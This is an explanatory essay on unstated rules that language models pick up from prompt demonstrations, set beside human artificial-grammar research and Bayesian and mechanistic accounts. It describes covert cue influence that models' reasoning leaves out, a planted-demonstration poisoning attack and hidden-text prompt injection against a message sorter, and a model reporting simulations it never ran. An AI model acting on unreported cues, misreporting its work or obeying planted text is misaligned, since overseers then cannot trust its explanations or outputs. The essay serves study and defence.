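# Hidden rules that language models pick up from prompts: a reliability risk and a means of attack

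## What it means for a model to pick up a rule nobody stated

A large language model is a program that continues text. It receives a prompt, which may contain instructions, documents, examples and a question, and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it answers, but it can still learn a task from the prompt. If the prompt contains a few demonstrations (worked examples that usually pair an input with its correct output), the model tends to treat the next input the same way. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning, and they call putting demonstrations in a prompt few-shot prompting.

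A handful of examples in a prompt nearly always fits more than one rule. The model may therefore act on a rule that the person who wrote the prompt never had in mind, and its explanation of the answer may leave that rule out. People do something similar in implicit learning, when they learn a regularity without intending to and without being able to state it fully. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, trace this idea back to experiments from 1967. When a language model picks up an unstated rule, it can make puzzling mistakes, or an attacker can use the rule to control its output.

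### Sixteen customer messages

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "routine". A developer writes a prompt with sixteen correctly labelled demonstrations, eight of each kind. A burst pipe is urgent and a question about opening hours is routine. The urgent messages happen to come from a chat window, where people in a hurry leave off the final full stop, while the routine ones come from email. As a result, only the routine messages end with a full stop.

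Two rules now fit the data: the intended one, which goes by how soon the customer needs help, and an unintended one, which goes by the last character. They disagree only on kinds of message the prompt does not contain, such as an urgent message with a full stop ("Water is coming through the ceiling.") or a non-urgent one without ("what time do you close on sunday"). If the developer tests the system on more messages from the same two channels, both rules score perfectly, so the test cannot show which one the model is using.

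Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested something very close to this on two versions of GPT-3, a now-retired OpenAI model. Each prompt held sixteen labelled reviews. The eight positive ones ended with an exclamation mark and the eight negative ones with a full stop. They then tested each model on 1,200 reviews in which sentiment and punctuation disagreed. The original GPT-3 went by sentiment 98.3% of the time, and a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions went by sentiment 99.1% of the time.

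That is only partly reassuring for the message sorter, because the preference depended heavily on the task. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the genre of the text also lined up with the labels, the original model went by genre in 88.5% of the conflict cases. A strong preference could also work against what the prompt's author wanted. When Si and colleagues made punctuation the intended rule and replaced half the demonstrations with ones that only punctuation could explain, the instruction-trained model still followed sentiment 98% of the time. A rule is therefore unintended if it differs from the one the prompt's author wanted, even if it looks sensible.

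The problem persists in newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two pools of demonstrations on Qwen models of 30 and 235 billion parameters, using tasks such as matching a country to its sport. Accuracy was lower when several relations could explain the demonstrations than when only one could, and the gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. Extra examples therefore helped more when they ruled out other relations. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current Claude models, similarly advises varying the examples enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns".

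### Influence

Suppose the sorter marks the question about Sunday hours as urgent. The pattern in the prompt may not be the cause. The model may simply have erred, or training may already have inclined it to read unpunctuated messages as hurried. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model has before it sees any demonstration, from "acquired" ones, which it takes from the demonstrations. Only an acquired shortcut is a rule picked up from the prompt, and a single wrong answer does not show which kind produced it.

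A comparison can. Influence is how much more often outputs follow the rule when the prompt contains the pattern than when somebody has broken it:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{output follows the rule} \mid \text{patterned prompt}) - P(\text{same output} \mid \text{matched prompt, pattern broken})$$

For the sorter, the matched prompt keeps the same sixteen messages, with the same labels in the same order. Only the full stops change, so that half the urgent messages and half the routine messages have one. The test messages must be ones that would get different labels under the two rules. Suppose the developer collects 200 routine questions that lack a full stop. If the model labels 45% of them "urgent" with the patterned prompt and 15% with the matched prompt, the pattern's influence is 30 percentage points, because 15% would be mislabelled even without the pattern.

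Subtracting averages can hide a cue's effect. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, study multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer. One cue, described in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), is a black square placed beside every correct answer in the demonstrations and then beside a wrong answer in the test question. It is a cruder version of the missing full stop. If a model switched towards the cued answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the difference between the averages would be zero even though the cue had changed every answer. Imran and colleagues therefore count the switches in each direction, question by question.

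Some of the switches counted will be noise, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore test whether switches in one direction outnumber switches in the other by more than chance allows. Their test guards against false alarms but misses a factor that causes equal numbers of switches in both directions. Running each prompt many times avoids both problems but requires many more calls to the model.

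### Report rate, and what makes a rule covert

The report rate is the share of influenced outputs for which the model's explanation names the rule. The explanation may be the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, or a reply to a later question, as when Ma and Xu asked their models how they had decided. The two may disagree, so a report rate means little unless the researcher says which explanation it comes from.

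The rate at which a model reports a pattern should be calculated only from answers the pattern affected, since the others can't show whether the model reports it when it counts. Researchers can't tell from a single answer what caused it, so they use the answers that changed between the paired prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues do this, and they are fairly strict about what counts as naming a factor. Repeating a detail from the input is not enough. The reasoning has to treat the detail as bearing on the decision, although dismissing it as "not a factor" also counts.

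One of their cases includes both measurements. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, acted as a loan officer on 2,500 applications. Adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning 12.4% of the time. In one printed example, it instead called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version and acceptable in the other. No demonstrations had taught the model this bias, so it was instinctive, but the same measurement works for rules picked up from a prompt.

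A covert rule is one with high influence and a low report rate. The thresholds for "high" and "low" are a matter of choice. Arcuschin and colleagues set the maximum report rate at 30%, partly to allow for errors by the model that judges the explanations. They require the influence to be statistically significant, which an effect as small as 3.7 points can be in a large sample. A developer whose sorter misplaces emergencies might reasonably choose different thresholds.

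The word "covert" describes behaviour in which a model's outputs shift with the pattern but its explanations do not mention it. The word does not imply that the model is conscious or unconscious of the rule, or that it means to hide anything. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly treat the chain of thought as an output that people can monitor, without assuming that it records the computation behind the answer.

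Neither measurement can replace the other. If the sorter's explanations never mention full stops, it may simply be ignoring them. If full stops strongly influence its answers, a reader of the explanations may still not notice. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, found that models differ in whether their reasoning mentions a pattern they are using. They made 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options, and chose the "correct" option at random, so that a model should score about 25%. Then they put the correct answer in the same position in the five demonstrations and in the test question. Some models scored above 95%. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without referring to them. Gemma 3 27B exploited the position much less reliably. The experiment shows that a model can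 use a regularity without mentioning it. It does not show that the model would prefer the regularity to a real question's content, because nonsense questions have no intended rule to compete with it, and copying the position is about the best guess available.

A rule can also strongly influence a model that openly mentions it in its reasoning. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on screenshots of repeated page elements, one of which had been altered, and asked for the altered element's properties. ChatGPT-5.3 conformed to the repeated pattern 93.2% of the time, and about 40% with more reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out that one card was roughly 118% of the normal width, noted that this would round to the correct 120%, and then answered 100% because that was more consistent with the pattern. The rule was not covert in that case, because Claude gave it as the reason for its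 wrong answer.

Training meant to reduce the influence of cues can make a model mention them less often without measurably reducing their influence. Imran and colleagues used an existing method to train models to respond to a cued question as they would to the plain one. In GPT-OSS 20B, mentions of cues outside the training set dropped substantially, but the average influence of those cues did not measurably fall. Anyone who tracked only the mentions would have concluded that the cues had stopped working.

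### Accidents, planted patterns and hidden instructions

In the sorting example, the pattern is an accident of where the messages came from, but somebody could also plant it deliberately. Suppose the company adds customers' past messages to its pool of demonstrations. An attacker submits real emergencies without a full stop and dull questions with one, and staff label them all correctly. The attacker can then move any complaint to the front of the queue by leaving off the full stop. Research on poisoned demonstrations covers this kind of attack. The planted prompt could be identical to the accidental one, so the model would have no basis for treating it differently. The difference is that an attacker can choose a feature that reviewers will overlook and knows which later messages will exploit it.

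A hidden instruction differs from an unstated rule because it is written out in the text. For example, a customer might write at the foot of an email, in white letters on a white background, that the system must mark the message urgent. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in material the model fetches. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes the indirect form as entering through tool output and planting a third party's instructions. A reviewer who finds the instruction can read it, and a filter can search for text that gives orders. By contrast, no sentence in the sorter's prompt mentions punctuation, every label is right, and deleting any one demonstration leaves the pattern intact.

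A model can behave in a way nobody asked for without having inferred a rule from examples. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that text unrelated to the task could push models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters towards the first answer option, or towards even numbers, without telling them to do so. This kind of steering doesn't require a pattern across demonstrations. That is a good reason for the matched prompt to keep everything except the pattern, since otherwise an incidental change of wording might explain the effect.

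### Who writes into the context

A pattern can come from any part of the context, which is all the tokens the model has when it produces the next one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* includes system instructions, tools, external data and message history in the context. The developer writes the system instructions and tool descriptions, and usually picks the demonstrations. The user writes the current request and may paste in examples. Retrieved documents, such as web pages, files and search results, come from people the developer and user may not know.

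Stored examples are another source. A system can save past cases and insert them into the prompt when a similar case arrives, and an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) can save notes and read them in a later session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads project files named CLAUDE.md when it starts, so anyone who can edit such a file can add text to the model's context.

A model's own earlier turns can also affect its answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted mistakes into a model's record of its previous answers and found that accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the share of mistakes rose. Among models that answered without a chain of thought, larger ones fared no better. Later work found large differences between models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how closely accuracy in a clean context correlated with accuracy on the same problems after two wrong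 earlier turns. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, whose success in a clean context was therefore a poor guide to its success after errors. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse at an arithmetic puzzle even after correctly judging an earlier draft wrong, while models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered.

Repeating one's own errors is less specific than following a rule about full stops, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers in-context learning only as a possible explanation. Still, earlier outputs can clearly affect a model much as demonstrations do. If the message sorter saves its own labels for reuse, a few unpunctuated questions that it wrongly marked urgent will return as demonstrations, this time with incorrect labels that support the full-stop rule and contradict the intended one.

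## Artificial grammar experiments on people

Arthur Reber, the American psychologist who ran the 1967 experiments, also coined the term "implicit learning". His broader interest was language. *Implicit Learning: 50 Years On* recounts that the grammars linguists were then writing looked too complex for a small child to learn, so some people supposed that children are born with them. Reber instead tried to reproduce the learning in a laboratory with an artificial grammar, a small invented set of rules that generates strings of letters.

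His basic procedure is still in use. The experimenter generates strings from the grammar and asks people to memorise some of them, describing the task as a simple memory test. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were. Finally, the participants sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that break them. Even a perfect memory of the studied strings would not supply the answers, because none of those strings appear in the test.

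### A grammar small enough to write out

Reber used finite-state grammars, in which the letters allowed next depend only on the current position in a diagram (a "state"), not on the route taken to it. The grammar below comes from a 1977 experiment by Reber and Lewis. *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks* (Fallshore and Schooler, 1993) used it again. Each state has two possible next letters.

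| Current state | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Start | T, go to A | P, go to B |
| A | S, stay in A | X, go to C |
| B | T, stay in B | V, go to D |
| C | X, go to B | S, end |
| D | P, go to C | V, end |

The grammar accepts TXS because T leads to A, X leads to C, and S ends the string. It accepts PTVPS because P leads to B, T stays there, V leads to D, P leads to C, and S ends the string. It also accepts TSXXVV (the path is A, A again, C, B, D, end). It rejects PTVSS because the first three letters lead to D, which allows only P or V, and the fourth letter is S. The loops at A and B allow arbitrarily long strings, but only 43 strings have eight letters or fewer.

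Fallshore and Schooler's students memorised 15 of those 43 strings. They saw three at a time, for five seconds each, and normally moved on after writing all three correctly twice in a row. The test contained 22 other grammatical strings and 22 that the researchers had made ungrammatical by changing one letter. Students judged each string twice, for a total of 88 judgements, and guessing would get about 44 right. Eleven students who had spent the interval before the test writing about a sport averaged 56.1 correct, or 64%.

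### What people could do and what they could say

That score is typical for this kind of experiment. *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) reports a usual figure of about 65%, well above chance but far from mastery. In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2019), 30 people got much more practice on two finite-state grammars. Each person judged 480 strings and was given the correct answer after every judgement. Their accuracy rose above chance, and rose again when they could consult a printed diagram of the grammar. Before they saw the diagram, none could report any part of the rules.

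Participants can sometimes describe part of what they have learned. Reber and Allen observed in 1978 that much of what their participants could put into words concerned which pairs of letters were allowed. Such reports are therefore better described as incomplete than as absent, and the letter pairs turn out to matter a good deal.

Fifty per cent is not a fully reliable baseline either, because people have preferences about letter strings before they study any. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey found in 1984 that people who had never seen the grammatical strings still scored above 50%. In *The Use of Control Groups in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) traced these untrained groups' judgements to features not specific to the grammar. Trained groups did not show the same biases, so subtracting an untrained group's score from a trained group's gives a misleading result. People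 who had studied scrambled strings showed fewer biases, and they are a closer equivalent than untrained people to the matched prompt used to measure influence in a language model.

In 1976 Reber found that people told to search for rules while memorising learned less well than people who simply memorised, but the effect is not reliable. When Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) compared the two kinds of instruction in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, the searchers scored 60.2% and the memorisers 63.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Where searching does harm learning, it may do so only because it takes attention away from the letters.

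Fallshore and Schooler avoided that difficulty by asking for the rules after the memorising was over. Ten students spent four minutes writing down the rules they had learned, while the other eleven wrote down the rules of a sport. The first group then averaged 47.7 correct out of 88, or 54%, while the second averaged 64%. The researchers suggest that putting the rules into words made people rely on knowledge they could express and neglect more useful knowledge they could not. If so, asking people to explain their performance can change it. The result comes from 21 students, after the researchers excluded six who had not learned enough strings, and Fallshore and Schooler call the evidence preliminary.

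People can reportedly apply what they learned about a grammar to strings made of different letters. If K, D and L replace P, T and V, for example, PTTVV becomes KDDLL, which shares no letters with anything the person studied. Reber reported in 1969 that people memorising lists of strings did just as well when the letters changed and the grammar stayed the same, but did worse when the grammar changed. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*, found that accuracy was lower with new letters but still above chance. Healthy volunteers scored 59.9% on one pair of grammars and 65.5% on another when the letters were the same at study and test, compared with 56.1% and 60.7% when the letters were new.

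Transfer of this kind requires something more general than a memory of particular letters, but not necessarily knowledge of the grammar. KDDLL has the shape "one letter, then two doubles", and a person could recognise that shape without knowing anything about states. Later studies found that transfer depended on such simple features, especially repetitions at the start or end of a string. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, added that people might do the abstraction consciously during the test, as they work out what the new letters have in common with the old ones.

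### Rules, fragments or remembered strings

Reber himself concluded that people unconsciously abstract the structure of the grammar. One of his main pieces of evidence was the 1977 experiment with Lewis, in which people memorised a sample of a grammar's strings and then rearranged scrambled letters to make new ones. They seemed to have learned the grammar behind the sample, because the frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions correlated at 0.72 with those in the grammar's full set of strings, but at only 0.04 with those in the sample they had studied.

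Perruchet and Pacteau attributed the result to how the puzzles were made. Reber and Lewis had scrambled the strings they had left out of the sample, so letters that were rare in the sample were common in the puzzles. The available letters alone would have made the solutions more like the full set. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992) discussed the same result again at length in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*.

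Their alternative is that people mostly learn fragments. In the grammar above, S never follows V, and anyone who has learned that can reject PTVSS without knowing about states or arrows. Someone who knew only the permitted pairs would wrongly accept TXXS, because TX and XS both occur in TXS, XX occurs in TSXXVV, and the string begins and ends with permitted letters. It is ungrammatical because the second X leads to state B, which does not allow S. When the task is repeated with a language model, correct answers could likewise come from learning either the grammar or fragments of it.

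Perruchet and Pacteau tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, some students spent ten minutes studying whole strings while others studied a list of 51 separate pairs, which gave them no chance to learn a grammar. The pairs group scored 57.2%, somewhat below the others. The whole difference came from test strings with an illegal first letter, which students could not identify from a list of pairs. Without those strings, the pairs group scored 61.0% and the strings group 59.3%.

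The second experiment used strings like TXXS. Perruchet and Pacteau took the percentage of ungrammatical strings that people rejected and subtracted the percentage of grammatical strings they wrongly rejected, so guessing gives a score of zero. The score was 19.6 for strings containing an illegal pair and 7.0 for strings with legal pairs in the wrong place. The second score was poor but reliably better than that of a control group that had studied scrambled strings, so people had learned a little more than which pairs were legal. Much of this extra knowledge seemed to concern the opening pair of a string.

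In the third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated how sure they were of having seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate a judge that rejected any string containing an unrecognised pair. The simulated judge scored 18.9 on the first experiment's test, where real students had scored 17.2. This is good evidence that recognising pairs would be enough to produce the usual performance, but weaker evidence that people judge that way, partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for "unrecognised" to make the simulated number of rejections match the real one.

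Lee Brooks proposed another alternative, in which people compare a test string with whole strings they remember. A student who had memorised PTTTVPS might accept PTTTTVPS because the two look alike. In 1992, Vokey and Brooks separated resemblance from grammar by building test strings that could be ungrammatical but similar to a studied string, or grammatical but unlike any studied string. Both similarity and grammaticality affected people's judgements.

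However, a string that resembles a studied one also tends to share its fragments. Knowlton and Squire measured this overlap as "chunk strength", the average number of times that a test string's pairs and triplets appeared in the study set. When they equalised chunk strength in a 1994 experiment, the effect of whole-string similarity disappeared. The similarity account is stronger when people study a few strings repeatedly, because they then have whole strings to compare with.

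In 1996 Knowlton and Squire used artificial grammars to test the fragment account, varying chunk strength and grammaticality separately. They tested 18 healthy people and 11 patients with amnesia, and measured the percentage of strings that each group accepted as grammatical.

| Test strings | Healthy group | Patients with amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, common fragments | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Grammatical, rare fragments | 62.5 | 63.7 |
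| Ungrammatical, common fragments | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Ungrammatical, rare fragments | 28.1 | 30.7 |

People accepted grammatical strings with rare fragments no less often than those with common ones. Common fragments mainly made people more likely to accept ungrammatical strings. People were therefore not relying only on how often pairs and triplets of letters had appeared, though Knowlton and Squire concede that they need not have been using the grammar either. People might have learned longer fragments, or found some letter groups more noticeable than others.

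### When knowledge counts as unreportable

If people judge strings by their letter pairs, they may fail to describe the grammar because they never learned it, so this failure doesn't show that their knowledge is unconscious. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, turned this problem into two requirements for any claim that learning is unconscious. The information criterion requires researchers to ask about the same information that produced the performance. The sensitivity criterion requires that the question be able to bring out all the relevant knowledge the person is conscious of. They concluded that no research they reviewed had convincingly met both.

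Open-ended questions are not a sensitive test of what people know, because a person may keep quiet about a hunch or forget it before the interview. In 1984, Dulany and colleagues used a more direct method. They had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and rules reconstructed from the marks predicted people's judgements without a significant remainder. The marks still leave some doubt about what people knew, since someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, not allowed in fourth place, or not allowed after R. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry found that people's assessments of isolated parts of strings could account for their classifications, although free description did not reveal the same knowledge.

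The weakness of a more sensitive test is that a person can tick "seen before" because a pair of letters feels familiar, without consciously remembering it. The underlying problem, according to Paul Reber (2013), is that healthy people form implicit and explicit memories at the same time, and that defining implicit memory in terms of awareness requires a precise account of consciousness. Some researchers have proposed dropping the term "implicit".

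Zoltan Dienes and his colleagues responded in 1995 by asking people what they thought of their own answers. Their guessing criterion is met if the answers people call guesses are right more often than chance, which means people know something without knowing that they know it. Their zero-correlation criterion is met if people are no more accurate when they feel sure, which means they cannot tell their knowledge from their guesses. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment that met both criteria. Answers people called literal guesses were 65% correct, and confidence had no significant relation to accuracy. Only ten people contributed to the 65% figure, and a sample that small could easily miss a real relation between confidence and accuracy.

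In 2005 Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguished two kinds of knowledge in these experiments. Judgement knowledge is knowledge that a particular string is grammatical. Structural knowledge is knowledge of what makes it grammatical, such as the fact that S never follows V. Native speakers often have judgement knowledge without structural knowledge. They can be certain that a sentence is wrong without knowing why. Dienes and Scott therefore asked people whether each judgement came from a guess, intuition, memory or a rule. A person who answers "intuition" is aware of knowing the answer but not of the structure behind it.

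The guessing and zero-correlation criteria test judgement knowledge. Under both, someone who is rightly confident does not count as having unconscious judgement knowledge, but they may still be unable to describe the rule at all. The report rate for a language model concerns structural knowledge, since it counts explanations that name the rule. A model's statement that it is 90% sure of its answer does not affect this rate.

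Another approach tests whether people can control how they use what they know. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* used grammars with dependencies between distant parts of a sequence, so that some violations left the local fragments intact. When asked to pick the item that *broke* the pattern, people were still quite likely to pick the grammatical one. They also tended to choose correctly when they believed they were guessing. This held even when an item violated only distant dependencies. These findings are some of the better evidence against the view that people learn only fragments and can always recall them.

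In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had people bet money instead of reporting their confidence. In one experiment, people bet a small or a large sum on each grammaticality judgement. At even odds, a stake of $s$ on an answer with probability $p$ of being right gains $s(2p-1)$ on average, so anyone who is right more than half the time would win the most on average by always betting the large sum. People often bet the small sum on correct judgements, which Persaud and colleagues took as a sign that people did not know they were right. But a person who is 65% sure might prefer the small bet out of caution. Dienes and Anil Seth compared wagers with confidence ratings in 2010 and found that risk aversion affected the wagers, which were no more sensitive to conscious knowledge than the ratings.

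Research on amnesia avoids asking people to assess their own minds. Patients with amnesia have badly impaired conscious memory for recent events, so they should classify strings poorly if the task depends on that memory. In Knowlton and Squire's table, their scores are almost the same as the healthy group's. They did not compensate by remembering fragments. In a second experiment, nine patients correctly identified 57.7% of pairs and triplets as seen or unseen, marginally above chance, compared with 67.4% for healthy people. The patients could use fragments about as well as healthy people but were worse at recognising them.

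I find that pattern

 hard to square with the claim that classification runs entirely on conscious memory. It does not prove that there are two separate memory systems, though. The groups were small, and sorting strings may simply require less of a memory than recognising fragments does, in which case one weakened system could produce the same gap.

### Recent tests

Newer experiments give people fewer reasons to think about rules than the old procedure did. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars of Various Complexity*, Lavrova and Scolari (2025) had 64 students retype 50 strings described as messages from an alien called Lumi. The students weren't told about rules or asked to memorise anything. They then judged whether new strings belonged to the alien language. The ungrammatical strings had two neighbouring letters swapped, such as ZDTPJ instead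 of ZDPTJ.

The students' accuracy was 54% for both a simpler and a more complex grammar, barely but reliably above chance. They did better than chance at accepting grammatical strings but not at rejecting ungrammatical ones. Their least confident answers were 52% correct for the simpler grammar and 49% for the complex one, so the guessing criterion gave no sign of unconscious knowledge. This is weak evidence against such knowledge, because the students had learned so little. About 45% of them said they had relied on memory or a rule, yet when Lavrova and Scolari asked for the rules, some named individual letters and nobody described a meaningful pattern. The same answers can therefore seem to draw on conscious knowledge by one measure and on knowledge people can't report by another.

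*Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* reports three experiments that found no evidence of this learning in the speed of people's responses. When people judge strings directly, however, Reber's 1967 result has held up across many grammars, including in studies by researchers who reject his explanation. Participants do better than chance but cannot fully say how. Researchers still dispute whether people use abstract rules, fragments or some mixture, and how much of that knowledge is unconscious.

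## How a language model infers a rule from its prompt

Experiments show that people learn something from letter strings, but researchers have to infer the learning process from their answers. Language models are easier to examine because researchers can record every number a model computes while it reads a prompt. They can also compare the model's answers with those of an ideal learner given the same demonstrations.

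### An ideal learner

The usual ideal is Bayesian inference, a way of revising the probabilities of competing explanations as evidence arrives. Let $C$ stand for the demonstrations in a prompt, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$. An ideal learner doesn't have to pick one rule $r$ that explains them. It takes every rule's prediction of the output $y$ for a new input $x$, and weights that prediction by the probability of the rule given the demonstrations:

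$$p(y \mid x, C) = \sum_r p(y \mid x, r)\, p(r \mid C), \qquad p(r \mid C) \propto p(r) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, r)$$

The prior, $p(r)$, is the rule's probability before the learner has seen any demonstrations. The product measures how well the rule predicts the outputs in the prompt. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the learner rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

In the message sorter example, using invented numbers, the intended rule (urgency) is 50 times as likely as the surface rule (the missing full stop) before any demonstrations. Urgency is a matter of judgement, so the intended rule gives each correct label a probability of only 0.9, while the surface rule gives it 0.99. Each demonstration therefore favours the surface rule by a factor of 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. This is very weak evidence, but it accumulates, and after $n$ demonstrations the odds on the intended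 rule over the surface rule are $50/1.1^n$.

| Demonstrations | Odds on the intended rule | Chance of marking the Sunday question "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 1 | 11.7% |
| 16 | 10.9 to 1 | 17.5% |
| 41 | 1.004 to 1 | 54.4% |
| 42 | 0.91 to 1 | 56.5% |
| 42, the last a counterexample | 90 to 1 | 11.0% |

After 16 demonstrations, the intended rule is still about 11 times as probable as the surface rule, and the surface rule becomes more probable only at the 42nd. But the surface rule affects the answers well before then. With the matched prompt, in which half the demonstrations contradict the surface rule, the learner would mark the Sunday question urgent 10% of the time, which is the intended rule's error rate. Measured against that 10%, the pattern's influence is 7.5 percentage points after 16 demonstrations and 46.5 points after 42.

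A counterexample is much stronger evidence. Suppose one demonstration is an urgent message that ends with a full stop. The intended rule gives its label a probability of 0.9 and the surface rule gives it 0.01, so the demonstration favours the intended rule by 90 to 1. Cancelling that out would take 48 more patterned demonstrations, so adding counterexamples is an obvious defence.

### Where the rules come from

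*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that models learn to make such inferences from ordinary text. A document tends to stick to one subject and format, which the paper calls its latent concept. A model that recognises a short biography can predict that a nationality will follow the name, and then an occupation. A prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities calls for the same inference, even though a real biography would not go straight from "German" to the next person's name, "Mahatma Gandhi".

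Xie and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof compares the true concept with each rival. If the rival predicts the demonstrations worse on average, its weight shrinks exponentially with their number. The difference has to be large enough to outweigh the errors caused by the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, a condition they call distinguishability. A patterned prompt lacks this difference because the intended rule and the surface rule give the same label to every demonstration. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that more of the same demonstrations will lead the model to the intended rule.

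The theory also assumes that the model has learned its training text perfectly and that the intended concept is among those it learned. Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training two types of neural network on a small artificial dataset. Both types learned from demonstrations in their prompts, and this ability depended on the training documents having latent concepts. This shows that the explanation can work, but real training text is much messier.

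A better model doesn't remove ambiguity in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides in-context learning error into the gap between the trained model and the ideal learner, and the ideal learner's uncertainty about the task. That uncertainty doesn't depend on the model and shrinks only as the prompt supplies more information.

When the demonstrations fit two rules about equally well, the model's prior determines which one it follows. GPT-3's preference for sentiment over punctuation can be read as a measure of its prior. Si and colleagues also tried to shift such preferences by adding an instruction or by using label words whose meaning suited one of the rules. Many of these changes had some effect, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

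### Where real models depart from the ideal

Real models respond to the order of the demonstrations, although order makes no difference in the formula because it doesn't change a product. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites earlier findings that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt and behave like Bayesian learners only on average over many orderings.

Real models also seem to gain less from each additional example than the formula implies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to continue in character. The probability changed slowly at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. They describe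 the log-odds on the persona after $N$ examples as

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ comes from the prior, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is a discount. If $\alpha$ is zero, every example counts in full, as it does for the ideal learner. In the message sorter, a discount of 0.2 would delay the surface rule's lead from the 42nd demonstration to the 104th. The curve is still steep around the crossover, so a few more examples can noticeably change a model's behaviour there. Bigelow and colleagues found that their equation fits averages over many prompts better than individual results.

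More recent models can do the Bayesian calculation almost perfectly when the prompt supplies the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins and gave each model the prior probabilities of eight classes, the exact probability of each experimental result for each class, and then the results. Without a chain of thought, models soon drifted from the correct probabilities. The newer ones often ranked the right class as the most likely but gave it too high or too low a probability. With reasoning switched on, recent open-weight models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that has no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal learner once it could run Python code. Without code, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had not run.

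That test requires explicit calculation. Nobody tells the message sorter that there are two rules to compare or how likely each one is. A model that can apply Bayes' rule to stated probabilities may still weigh unstated rules badly, particularly if it has to produce a label immediately.

### Heads that copy and heads that represent a task

The Bayesian account describes which answers a model should give but doesn't explain how the model computes them. Most current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from some of the earlier tokens to the current position.

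An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which makes the model more likely to produce that token again. If "purple" followed "zandolex" earlier in the prompt, an induction head makes "purple" more likely the next time "zandolex" appears. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identified such heads by showing models a random sequence of 50 tokens twice. During the second copy, it measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. Because the tokens were random, knowledge of language could not help the models predict them.

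*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented induction heads as the main source of in-context learning, though its most direct evidence came from very small models. Later work identified heads that carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task. To test a head, researchers can average its output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then insert that average while the model processes a prompt with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrates the task. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

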